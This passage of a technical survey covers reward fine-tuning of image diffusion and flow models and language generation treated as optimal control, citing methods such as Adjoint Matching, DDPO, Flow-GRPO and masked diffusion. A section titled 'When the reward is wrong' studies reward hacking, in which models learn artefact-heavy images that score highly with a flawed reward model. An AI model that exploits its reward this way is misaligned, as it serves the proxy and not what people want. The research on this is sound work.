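2. Compute the gradient of the reward at the finished image and set the adjoint there to a(1) = −∇r/λ.
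3. Carry the adjoint back along the path with da/dt = −(∂b/∂x)ᵀ·a, where b is the drift of the original model.
4. Adjust the network so that u at each recorded state moves closer to −σ·a.

The full adjoint equation for the steered process has an extra term, −(∂u/∂x)ᵀ·(u + σ·a). At the optimum, u is the average of −σ·a over all paths through the same state, so the extra term averages to zero. Dropping it saves computation and leaves the solution unchanged. Away from the optimum, the simplified adjoint isn't the true gradient of the cost, so *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) calls it a surrogate. That paper also extends the loss to other noise schedules, which aren't guaranteed in general to avoid the bias. In the Gaussian example, −σ·a is the same for every path, so one exact regression finds the best control.

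Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on a text-to-image flow model, using ImageReward, a network trained to predict human preferences, as the reward. DRaFT, the main competing method, passes the reward's gradient back through one or more sampling steps and has no KL penalty. The table gives averages over three training runs, with about the same training time for each method. All samples come from the ODE. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues multiply the reward by a constant instead of dividing it by λ, so their constant of 12,500 appears here as λ = 1/12,500.

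| Method | Match with the prompt (ClipScore) | Predicted preference (HPSv2) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT, one step | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT, 40 steps | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Same control problem, differentiating through the path | 29.3 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1/1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1/12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

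Adjoint Matching and one-step DRaFT score almost the same on predicted preference, so Adjoint Matching's clearest gain is in diversity. It still loses about a third of the original diversity at the higher reward setting. Some of that loss is probably built into the target, since a small λ concentrates probability on the best-scoring images. HPSv2 was not the training reward, so the improvement carries over to at least one other model of human taste.

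### Learning from the reward's value alone

Adjoint Matching requires both a pretrained network that the developer can differentiate and a reward with a usable gradient. Some rewards, such as the size of the compressed image file or the number of objects a detector counts, have no such gradient. Policy-gradient methods need only the reward's value and access to the model's weights.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat every denoising step as a decision. The state is the prompt, the noise level and the noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. Each step is a draw from a bell curve, so its probability has a simple formula. Their method, DDPO, raises the probability of steps that belonged to high-reward runs, using

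gradient of the average reward = E[ r(x₁) · (sum over steps of ∇ log p(next image | current image)) ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 to make image files smaller or larger, with 398 animals as prompts, and to raise a predicted aesthetic score, with 45 animals. For the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO reached higher rewards on all three tasks than reward-weighted regression, which trains on the model's own images and gives the better ones more weight. In another test, the reward measured how well a vision-language model's description of each image matched the prompt. The fine-tuned model got better at prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original had never managed, but nearly all its images also became more cartoon-like. DDPO's objective has no KL penalty or other term to keep the model near its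 original distribution, and Black and colleagues left the problem of drifting too far for later work.

Policy gradient methods learn by comparing different outcomes, so they need randomness. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces a flow model's ODE with an SDE that has the same distribution at every noise level. The noise is added for exploration, but its strength is proportional to the memoryless schedule and equals it when the paper's scale factor is √2. For each prompt, Flow-GRPO generates a group of images, subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also includes a KL penalty, but dividing by the standard deviation changes the balance between reward and penalty from prompt to prompt, so the target isn't p* with the same λ for every prompt.

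Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions. Accuracy rose from 59% to 92% on prompts for a sign with specific words. The training rewards measured almost the same things as these tests, so the figures mainly show how well the method optimises its reward. Liu and colleagues also found little change in several measures of image quality.

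Training with 10 sampling steps per image instead of the usual 40 saved a great deal of computation. Solving the differential equation this coarsely gives worse images, but they are evidently good enough for telling which outputs to encourage. The improved network also works with the 40 finer steps used after training.

### Reweighting images and adding a side network

The formula for p* also leads to a method with no policy gradient. Yang and colleagues prove that one can generate images with the original model, weight each by exp(r/λ) and minimise the usual denoising loss. This works because the score that minimises this loss on the weighted images is the score of the target. The method needs only samples from the original model and their reward values, so the reward can be a black box.

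A few images can dominate the average. In the Gaussian example with reward x, the weights are exp(x/λ), and the effective share of useful samples is e^(−1/λ²). This share is 37% for λ = 1 but only 0.012% for λ = 1/3, where 10,000 images are about as useful as one. Yang and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their experiments by drawing new images from the current model after every two updates, but the theorem applies to images from the original model. If each round were trained to completion with the same weights, the mean in the example with λ = 1 would go to 1, 2, 3 and so on instead of stopping at 1.

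Their framework also suggests a form for the fine-tuned model. Because the optimum is the original process plus a correction, they freeze the original network and train a small side network that receives its predictions at each step. A developer can use this even if the original weights are secret, as long as the intermediate predictions are available. Yang and colleagues compared it with LoRA, which trains small additions inside the original network. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and counted how often HPSv2 preferred the new model's image to the original model's:

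| Training method | Side network | LoRA | Both, trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on images people preferred | 66.7% | 57.7% | 69.6% |
| Reward-weighted loss | 68.2% | 61.1% | 70.9% |
| Policy gradient (PPO) with KL penalty | 69.6% | 90.5% | 93.2% |

With the policy gradient, access to the original weights clearly matters more than the special form of the side network. That form still helps when the weights are hidden, since an almost identical side network without it scored only 52.0% with PPO. The test favours the new design because Yang and colleagues tried several strengths for the side network and reported the best, and because the reward in the last two rows was HPSv2, which was also the main test measure. They also ran a human evaluation of the PPO models.

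### Starting from data instead of a pretrained model

A KL penalty keeps the new model close to the pretrained one, mistakes included. Gao, Zha and Zhou (2024) avoid this in *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* by training without a pretrained model. Their agent's action replaces the score in the reverse SDE. The agent incurs a penalty at every moment for departing from the true score, and receives the reward at the end. Gao and colleagues estimate the true score as a ratio of two averages over example images.

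They prove that, with an entropy bonus for exploration, the best policy is Gaussian with a covariance they can calculate in advance. They then only have to learn its mean, using Jia and Zhou's continuous-time q-function. The agent needs data samples and observed rewards, but not the reward's formula or gradient.

The experiments cover a one-dimensional mixture of bell curves, a two-dimensional spiral called the Swiss roll, and CIFAR-10. On the Swiss roll, DDPO moved too far from the data. DPOK, a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty, did about as well as q-learning when it started from a good pretrained model, but much worse when the pretrained model was poor. Q-learning also outperformed DPOK on CIFAR-10. These results support the argument about inherited mistakes. They are weaker evidence for the continuous-time algorithm, because the two methods also differ in whether they use the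 data or a pretrained model as their reference. For large text-to-image systems, a good pretrained model is usually available, which removes the main reason to start from data.

### Is steering harder than regression?

Reinforcement learning is usually harder than supervised learning because the agent has to approximate a value function that nobody can observe directly. *Is RL fine-tuning harder than regression?* (Mou, 2025) proves that fine-tuning a diffusion model can avoid this difficulty, thanks to the linear equation for F. Since the pretrained drift and noise are known, we can compute every term in the equation except the reward.

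The simplest approach would be to record an intermediate state x(t) and train a model to predict exp(r/λ) from it. Mou points out that early states contain little information about the final reward, so the data are very noisy, and that an accurate estimate of F can still have an inaccurate slope, and the control depends on the slope. Mou instead seeks a function that satisfies the linear equation on average along observed paths, and measures errors in both F and its slope. Solving a series of least-squares problems gives this function, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of paths.

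The main theorem has the same form as the standard guarantee for regression:

error ≤ constant × (smallest error possible within the chosen class of functions) + terms that shrink with more data.

The constant doesn't depend on the length of the time step. If the chosen class can represent F almost exactly and is smooth enough, the last terms can shrink faster than the usual rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of paths. If the errors in F and its slope are small, the resulting control is close to optimal.

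The guarantee requires exact final rewards, or at least unbiased observations of exp(r/λ). It also requires noise throughout sampling, which rules out ODE samplers, and a convex class of functions, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. Neural networks of a fixed size don't form such a class. The constant can also become large when λ is small. With rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, exp(r/λ) varies by a factor of up to 485 million. Mou's paper shows that steering needn't be statistically harder than regression, but it is purely theoretical and doesn't test whether the method would beat Adjoint Matching or Flow-GRPO on real images.

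### When the reward is wrong

A reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and the control problem takes it literally. *GARDO* (2025) defines reward hacking as the case in which a model that is optimal for the stand-in does worse than the original model on the true reward. The Gaussian example shows how this happens even with a perfect solver. Suppose the reward model gives x, but the true quality is x − x²/4, which is highest at x = 2. The exact solutions are:

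| λ | Average measured reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 4 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 5 | −1.5 |

The measured reward increases with each row of the table, while quality peaks and then falls below the original model's. A better algorithm for the control problem would only produce these results more reliably.

The change can also be sudden. Suppose one in a million of the original model's images contains an artefact that the reward model mistakenly scores 1 point higher than everything else. At λ = 0.1, exp(r/λ) multiplies the odds of these images by about 22,000, so they make up 2% of the output. Lowering λ to 0.05 raises their share to 99.8%.

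Real reward models have similar flaws. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained on a wide range of rewards learned to produce unrealistic, artefact-heavy images with high scores. *GARDO* found that standard methods such as Flow-GRPO improved the score but reduced image quality when the reward measured only how well a program could read text in the image.

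Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. Liu and colleagues report that it prevents reward hacking in Flow-GRPO. Training with a suitable penalty took longer but reached the same high reward and preserved image quality. When they trained on predicted human preference without the penalty, the images for a given prompt looked increasingly alike. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the penalty mainly slows reward hacking. At similar rewards, models trained with and without it had similar flaws, such as repeated styles and missing backgrounds.

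The theory suggests how both could be right. Of all distributions with the same average reward, p* is the closest to the original model in KL divergence. An exact solution therefore avoids any change that isn't needed to reach that reward, such as a loss of variety. But if the only way to reach that reward is to leave out the background, p* will leave it out.

The penalty can reduce the measured reward only slightly. In figures collected by *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), Flow-GRPO raised PickScore, a prediction of human preference, from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it. The paper also lists DiffusionNFT, a newer method trained on several rewards at once, which reached 23.61 and beat penalised Flow-GRPO on the other four measures. The two methods differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much using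 several rewards helped.

Most proposed remedies change the reward or vary the penalty. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* trains on several rewards together, so an image that exploits one is likely to score lower on another. *GARDO* applies a stronger penalty where the reward is uncertain and avoids it elsewhere, because a uniform penalty also slows learning and discourages useful new kinds of image. Adjusting the penalty during training also reduced reward hacking in DiffusionNFT, and fewer of its images had the blank white backgrounds that the reward had encouraged.

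## Text generation as a controlled process in discrete time

Training a language model with a reward for its finished answer is almost the same control problem as training an image model in the same way. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) described language models as policies in this sense. As with images, developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model. The main difference is that each step is one token, and no solver setting can make it smaller.

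### The recursion for the value of a text

Let p(a|s) be the probability that the original model gives to token a after text s, and π(a|s) the probability under the new policy. The aim is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the texts that the new and original models write. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty splits into one term per token, and the Bellman equation is

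V(s) = maximum over π of Σ π(a|s)·[ V(s′) − β·log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) ].

Here s′ is the text after adding token a, the sum runs over all tokens, and the value of a finished text is its reward. To find the maximum, define

π*(a|s) = p(a|s)·exp(V(s′)/β)/Z, with Z = Σ p(a|s)·exp(V(s′)/β).

The sum in the Bellman equation then equals β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*), which is largest when π = π*, by the same argument as for the target distribution of images. The value is therefore

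V(s) = β·log Σ p(a|s)·exp(V(s′)/β).

Suppose the original model gives two possible answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β = 0.5. Then exp(1/0.5) = 7.39 and Z = 0.9 + 0.739 = 1.639. The second answer's probability rises to 0.739/1.639 = 0.45. The value is 0.5·log 1.639 = 0.25, which is the new policy's average reward of 0.45 minus a penalty of 0.20.

The recursion also changes the probabilities of earlier tokens, which receive no reward directly. Suppose the text reaches this choice only if the right earlier token is chosen, which has probability 0.5, and otherwise receives no reward. The value before that token is 0.5·log(0.5 × 1.639 + 0.5) = 0.14, and the right token's probability rises to 0.62. The probability of the whole rewarded text rises from 0.05 to 0.62 × 0.45 = 0.28. The closed-form target for diffusion models, the original probability times exp(reward/β),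 normalised, gives the same figure. The prompt is fixed, so there is no initial noise to bias the result.

Steering a diffusion model requires small steps because the best next-step distribution is otherwise no longer a bell curve. This derivation doesn't need small steps because a language model can already represent any distribution with nonzero probabilities over its tokens. Optimal steering only adds V(s′)/β to each token's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. The problem belongs to the linearly solvable class that Yang and colleagues use for diffusion, and exp(V(s)/β) is the average of exp(reward/β) over the original model's completions of s. Control theory therefore applies exactly, even though there is no differential equation. V is hard to compute because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion possible continuations after two tokens.

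### Why tokens have no continuous limit

A continuous limit requires a family of systems with ever smaller steps, but a language model can't append part of a token. Splitting tokens into letters would shorten the steps, but the splitting soon has to stop, and changing a single letter can still reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "now" becomes "not".

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) also point out in *What's the Magic Word?* that each new token comes either from the user or from the model, whereas in a system that follows an ODE, the control and the system's own motion normally act at the same time. The state becomes continuous if the model takes as input the average of the possible next tokens' vectors instead of one sampled token, but generation still advances in whole steps, and the model no longer reads ordinary text.

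### Repetition loops and the physics of escape

The sampling temperature T sets how randomly a language model chooses each token, and when T is low, models often get stuck repeating a phrase. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/T). Physicists use the same formula for the states of a system in contact with a heat bath, with minus the energy in place of the logit. Farid uses this correspondence to treat a repetition loop as an energy well that a particle can escape through random noise.

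If the repeated token's logit exceeds the next-highest logit by Δ, the probability of leaving the loop at that token is about exp(−Δ/T) at low temperatures. For Δ = 2, the probability is 1.8% at T = 0.5 and 0.03% at T = 0.25. This has the same form as the Arrhenius law, which chemists use to describe how reactions speed up with heat.

Farid tested the law on GPT-2 and a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. When the models always chose the most likely token, 37 of 40 prompts led each model into a loop. Farid then estimated Δ from how the escape probability changed with temperature. For the median loop, the estimate was within 7% of the directly measured gap. This agreement provides little evidence about the physics, because the law follows from the sampling formula whenever the logits are fixed.

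The change in the gap is more informative. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap in a loop grew from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With a single rival token and T = 0.5, the increase from 0.36 to 2.33 cuts the chance of leaving the loop at the smallest gap from 33% to 0.9%. The gap levels off in most loops, so a text would eventually leave, though perhaps not before it reaches its length limit. Larger Pythia models had larger gaps, with a final median of 3.0 at 70 million parameters and 4.8 at a billion.

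Farid also built three controllers from this analysis and tried them on GPT-2:

| Controller | Effect on exact loops | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the temperature when a loop starts | from 68% to 6% of texts, at a base temperature of 0.3 | 94% still repetitive |
| Go back to the start of the loop and sample again | none left at T = 0.5 | 91% still repetitive |
| Adjust the temperature continually by feedback | removed | 21% to 83% coherent |

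With a fixed temperature of 0.8, 82% of texts were coherent, and none of the controllers clearly improved on this. A text counted as coherent if it was neither unusually repetitive nor unusually improbable under another language model, whether or not it made sense. Farid attributes the result to repeated phrases remaining in the text, while the controllers change only the randomness of later choices. Editing the model's stored context or internal state might work better, but Farid leaves this for later work.

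### Prompts as control inputs

A user controls a language model's output mostly by choosing its input text. Bhargava and colleagues treat the prompt as the control and ask which outputs a prompt can produce. Given a fixed text x₀, an output y is reachable if some prompt u, placed before x₀, makes the model continue with y. The model always picks the most likely next token, and the user may not write y into the text as its continuation. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of examples if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of them, some prompt of at most k tokens produces the desired output.

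For one attention layer, they prove a limit on what k prompt tokens can do. Take the layer's output at position i without a prompt, and let w_i be the length of the part perpendicular to the desired output. No prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output if, at any position,

w_i > k·e^α·σ·M/g_i.

M is the greatest length of a prompt token's vector, and σ is the most that the value matrix can stretch a vector. g_i is the total unnormalised attention weight on the fixed text, and e^α is the largest unnormalised weight that a prompt token can receive. The prompt has to cancel the unwanted part, which enters the weighted sum with size g_i·w_i, and each prompt token can contribute at most e^α·σ·M against it.

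For example, let σ·M = 1, w_i = 0.5 and g_i = 100. Cancelling the unwanted part then takes at least 50 prompt tokens if each can receive a weight of at most 1, and at least 3 if each can receive a weight of up to 20. The bound is therefore most useful when prompt tokens can't receive much attention. It also doesn't cover a whole transformer, where later layers can amplify a small change.

Bhargava and colleagues then searched for prompts of up to ten tokens for Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, using short passages from Wikipedia as the fixed text:

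| Desired next token | Reachable with at most ten prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The one in the original passage | at least 97% of cases, all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | at least 85%, all three models |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46%, Falcon-7b |

These are lower limits, because the search can miss a prompt that works. In some cases, four or fewer prompt tokens made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A low probability under normal use therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce an output.

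The experiments cover only a single output token, and control over long texts must be much weaker. Each prompt leads to exactly one continuation, and Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at most about one in 65,000 of the possible eleven-token texts. Most of those texts are gibberish, so this fraction doesn't show how many sensible texts are unreachable.

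Later work adds other controls. *LiSeCo* (2024) changes the model's internal state at each layer as it generates text. Finding the best changes for all layers together would require dynamic programming through the whole network, so *LiSeCo* makes the smallest change needed at each layer to move the state into an allowed region. Each change has an exact formula but is optimal only for its own layer.

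Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, propose controllers for four nested processes, all described in discrete time: mixing information between tokens, passing through layers, generating an output and interacting with the outside world. They justify control during use by arguing that no training procedure can anticipate every situation a model will encounter. As Farid's results illustrate, such a controller also needs a control input that acts on the cause of the problem.

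### Text from random jumps

Continuous time returns in diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. The most common kind starts with a row of masks and gradually replaces them with tokens, using a network that predicts the token behind each mask. Let time t run from 0, when everything is masked, to 1, when the text is complete. In a short time h, a masked position turns into token j with probability

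h·p_j(x)/(1 − t),

where p_j(x) is the network's probability for that token given the partly masked text x. At t = 0.5 with h = 0.01, a masked position has a 2% chance of turning into some token. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 30%, the chance that it turns into "cat" is 0.6%.

Mathematicians call this a continuous-time Markov chain. Shorter steps make each change smaller in an ODE, but here a change always involves a whole token, so shorter steps only make a change less likely in any one step.

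Large steps cause errors because a sampler that fills several positions at once chooses their tokens independently. Suppose two masks should become "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. Filling both at once produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. With N equal steps, the two positions change in the same step with probability 1/N, so the error rate is 1/(2N), or 5% with ten steps. In *DiLaDiff*, Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues (2026) attribute a harsh trade-off between quality and speed to this failure to capture correlations.

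Finitely many steps are enough to remove the error. The network's prediction depends on the visible tokens and not on t, so it changes only when a token appears. A sampler that fills in L masks one at a time, in random order, therefore gives exactly the same distribution of texts as the continuous process, with L evaluations of the network. The continuous process also determines when each token appears, but those times aren't part of the finished text.

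*Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts diffusion models, which repeatedly refine the whole text, with ordinary language models, which fix each token in turn from left to right. In the basic masked process, however, tokens also never change once they appear, though they appear in a different order. Correcting an early mistake requires an extra rule for revising tokens. *Progressive Refinement Regulation for Accelerating Diffusion Language Model Decoding* (2026) lists several methods that learn such decisions, including some that use reinforcement learning to choose which masks to fill next.

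### Reward training for the jump process

Jump processes have their own HJB equation. If the state jumps from x to y at rate R(x→y; u) under control u, then in a short time h it moves to y with probability R·h and otherwise stays put. Substituting this into the Bellman equation and letting h go to zero gives

−∂V/∂t = maximum over u of [ r(x, u) + Σ R(x→y; u)·(V(y) − V(x)) ],

where r is the running reward and the sum runs over all other states y. The ordinary HJB equation multiplies a velocity by the slope of V. This one multiplies jump rates by differences in V, so it works even when there is nothing between one text and the next. With a KL penalty of strength β and freely adjustable rates, the best control multiplies each rate by exp((V(y) − V(x))/β). The token recursion changes each token's probability by the same factor.

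*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) derives its reward-training method from the control of jump processes. *A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory, including a q-function and policy gradients. The control is the set of token probabilities at each masked position, and the objective can reward half-finished texts as well as the final one.

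They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion language model, for 1,000 steps on each task and compared the result with three earlier methods. These are the accuracies for outputs of 128 tokens:

| Task | Original model | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.9% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 26.8% | 32.2% | 32.6% |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 21.2% | 64.9% | 64.8% |
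| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | 11.5% | 29.9% | 88.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 24.8% | 39.6% | 62.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 39.7% | 45.6% | 52.9% |

The gains over earlier methods are small in mathematics and large in Sudoku and programming. Zhang and colleagues attribute the Sudoku result mainly to an intermediate reward that penalises any character other than 1, 2, 3 or 4. The earlier methods received a reward only at the end and tended to learn to fill the grid with random digits, which are right about a quarter of the time. A discrete Bellman equation also allows intermediate rewards, so the Sudoku result is not evidence that continuous time helps. Giving the earlier methods the same intermediate reward would show how much the rest of the framework contributes.

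The practical algorithm also departs from the jump process by filling in the masks about which the network is most confident, one block of text at a time, instead of waiting for random jumps. To save computation, each update uses only eight of the denoising steps. The continuous theory supplies the objective and the general form of the update, but training takes place in discrete steps.

### Is language generation optimal control?

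*Language Generation as Optimal Control* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that control theory explains the weaknesses of existing language models, and that the paper's own model, Manta-LM, acts as an optimal closed-loop controller. Manta-LM compresses text into continuous vectors, uses flow matching to turn noise into such vectors, and decodes them into text.

They call ordinary language models "open-loop", but in control theory that term describes a system that follows a fixed plan without checking the results, like a toaster on a timer. An ordinary language model is closed-loop because it reads all the text so far, including its own mistakes, before choosing each token, even though it can't delete what it has written. The recursion at the start of this section gives the optimal closed-loop policy for such a model.

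Dong and colleagues also represent each new token as an instantaneous jump in continuous time, and find that the energy of the path, the integral of its squared speed, is infinite. They link this to the slowness of generating text one token at a time. But the infinity comes from treating a discrete-time process as continuous, and the same calculation would give infinite energy for a game of chess.

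The claim that Manta-LM is optimal rests on the fact that straight paths at constant speed take the least energy. But flow matching pairs noise and data at random, which generally doesn't minimise the energy needed to move one distribution onto the other. If both distributions are the same bell curve, leaving every point where it is takes the least energy, whereas flow matching shrinks the values and expands them again, as in the earlier example. Dong and colleagues describe the method as an approximation. Its training loss is the ordinary flow-matching loss, so the control theory motivates the design without changing how the model learns.

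The experiments support Manta-LM as a fast diffusion model. With 16 sampling steps, its texts had a perplexity of 46.9, against 78.3 for the masked diffusion model RADD, and were about as varied as RADD's. (Perplexity here measures how improbable the text is under another model, and lower is better.) With 256 steps, the perplexities were 23.6 and 32.7, but Manta-LM's texts were less varied, which can itself lower perplexity. For texts of 1,024 tokens, Manta-LM ran 4.6 times as fast as the fastest baseline. Much of this speedup probably comes from compressing the text fourfold, which makes each step nearly four times as fast.

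The evidence for self-correction is less clear. Dong and colleagues damaged texts and tested how well models repaired them. In their table, they report that Manta-LM's corrections had an average edit distance of 143.7 from the correct text and a similarity score of 0.899, but in their discussion they give these figures as 169.1 and 0.835. They also write that Qwen2.5-Instruct, an ordinary language model, preserves meaning well by rewriting whole sentences, but it has the lowest score for preserving meaning in their table. A separate reward model rated Qwen's corrections above Manta-LM's.

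Manta-LM also did slightly better than four Qwen models at filling a gap covering the middle 80% of a text. It scored 0.616 on a measure of similarity to human writing, against 0.593 for the best Qwen model. As the paper notes, ordinary models need special training to take account of the text after a gap, so Manta-LM's advantage may come simply from seeing the text on both sides.

Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues also generate text through compressed vectors in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, and concentrate on training the compression and the diffusion model together. *LangFlow* (2026) applies flow matching directly to the vectors of individual tokens. Dong and colleagues consider this space badly suited to flow matching, but *LangFlow* reports results that rival those of discrete diffusion. It trains the network to predict token probabilities and changes the time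 variable to suit language.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that Manta-LM may be less efficient than an ordinary language model at tasks that involve tool calls. A tool's result can arrive partway through an answer, and a model that generates one token at a time can continue from it.
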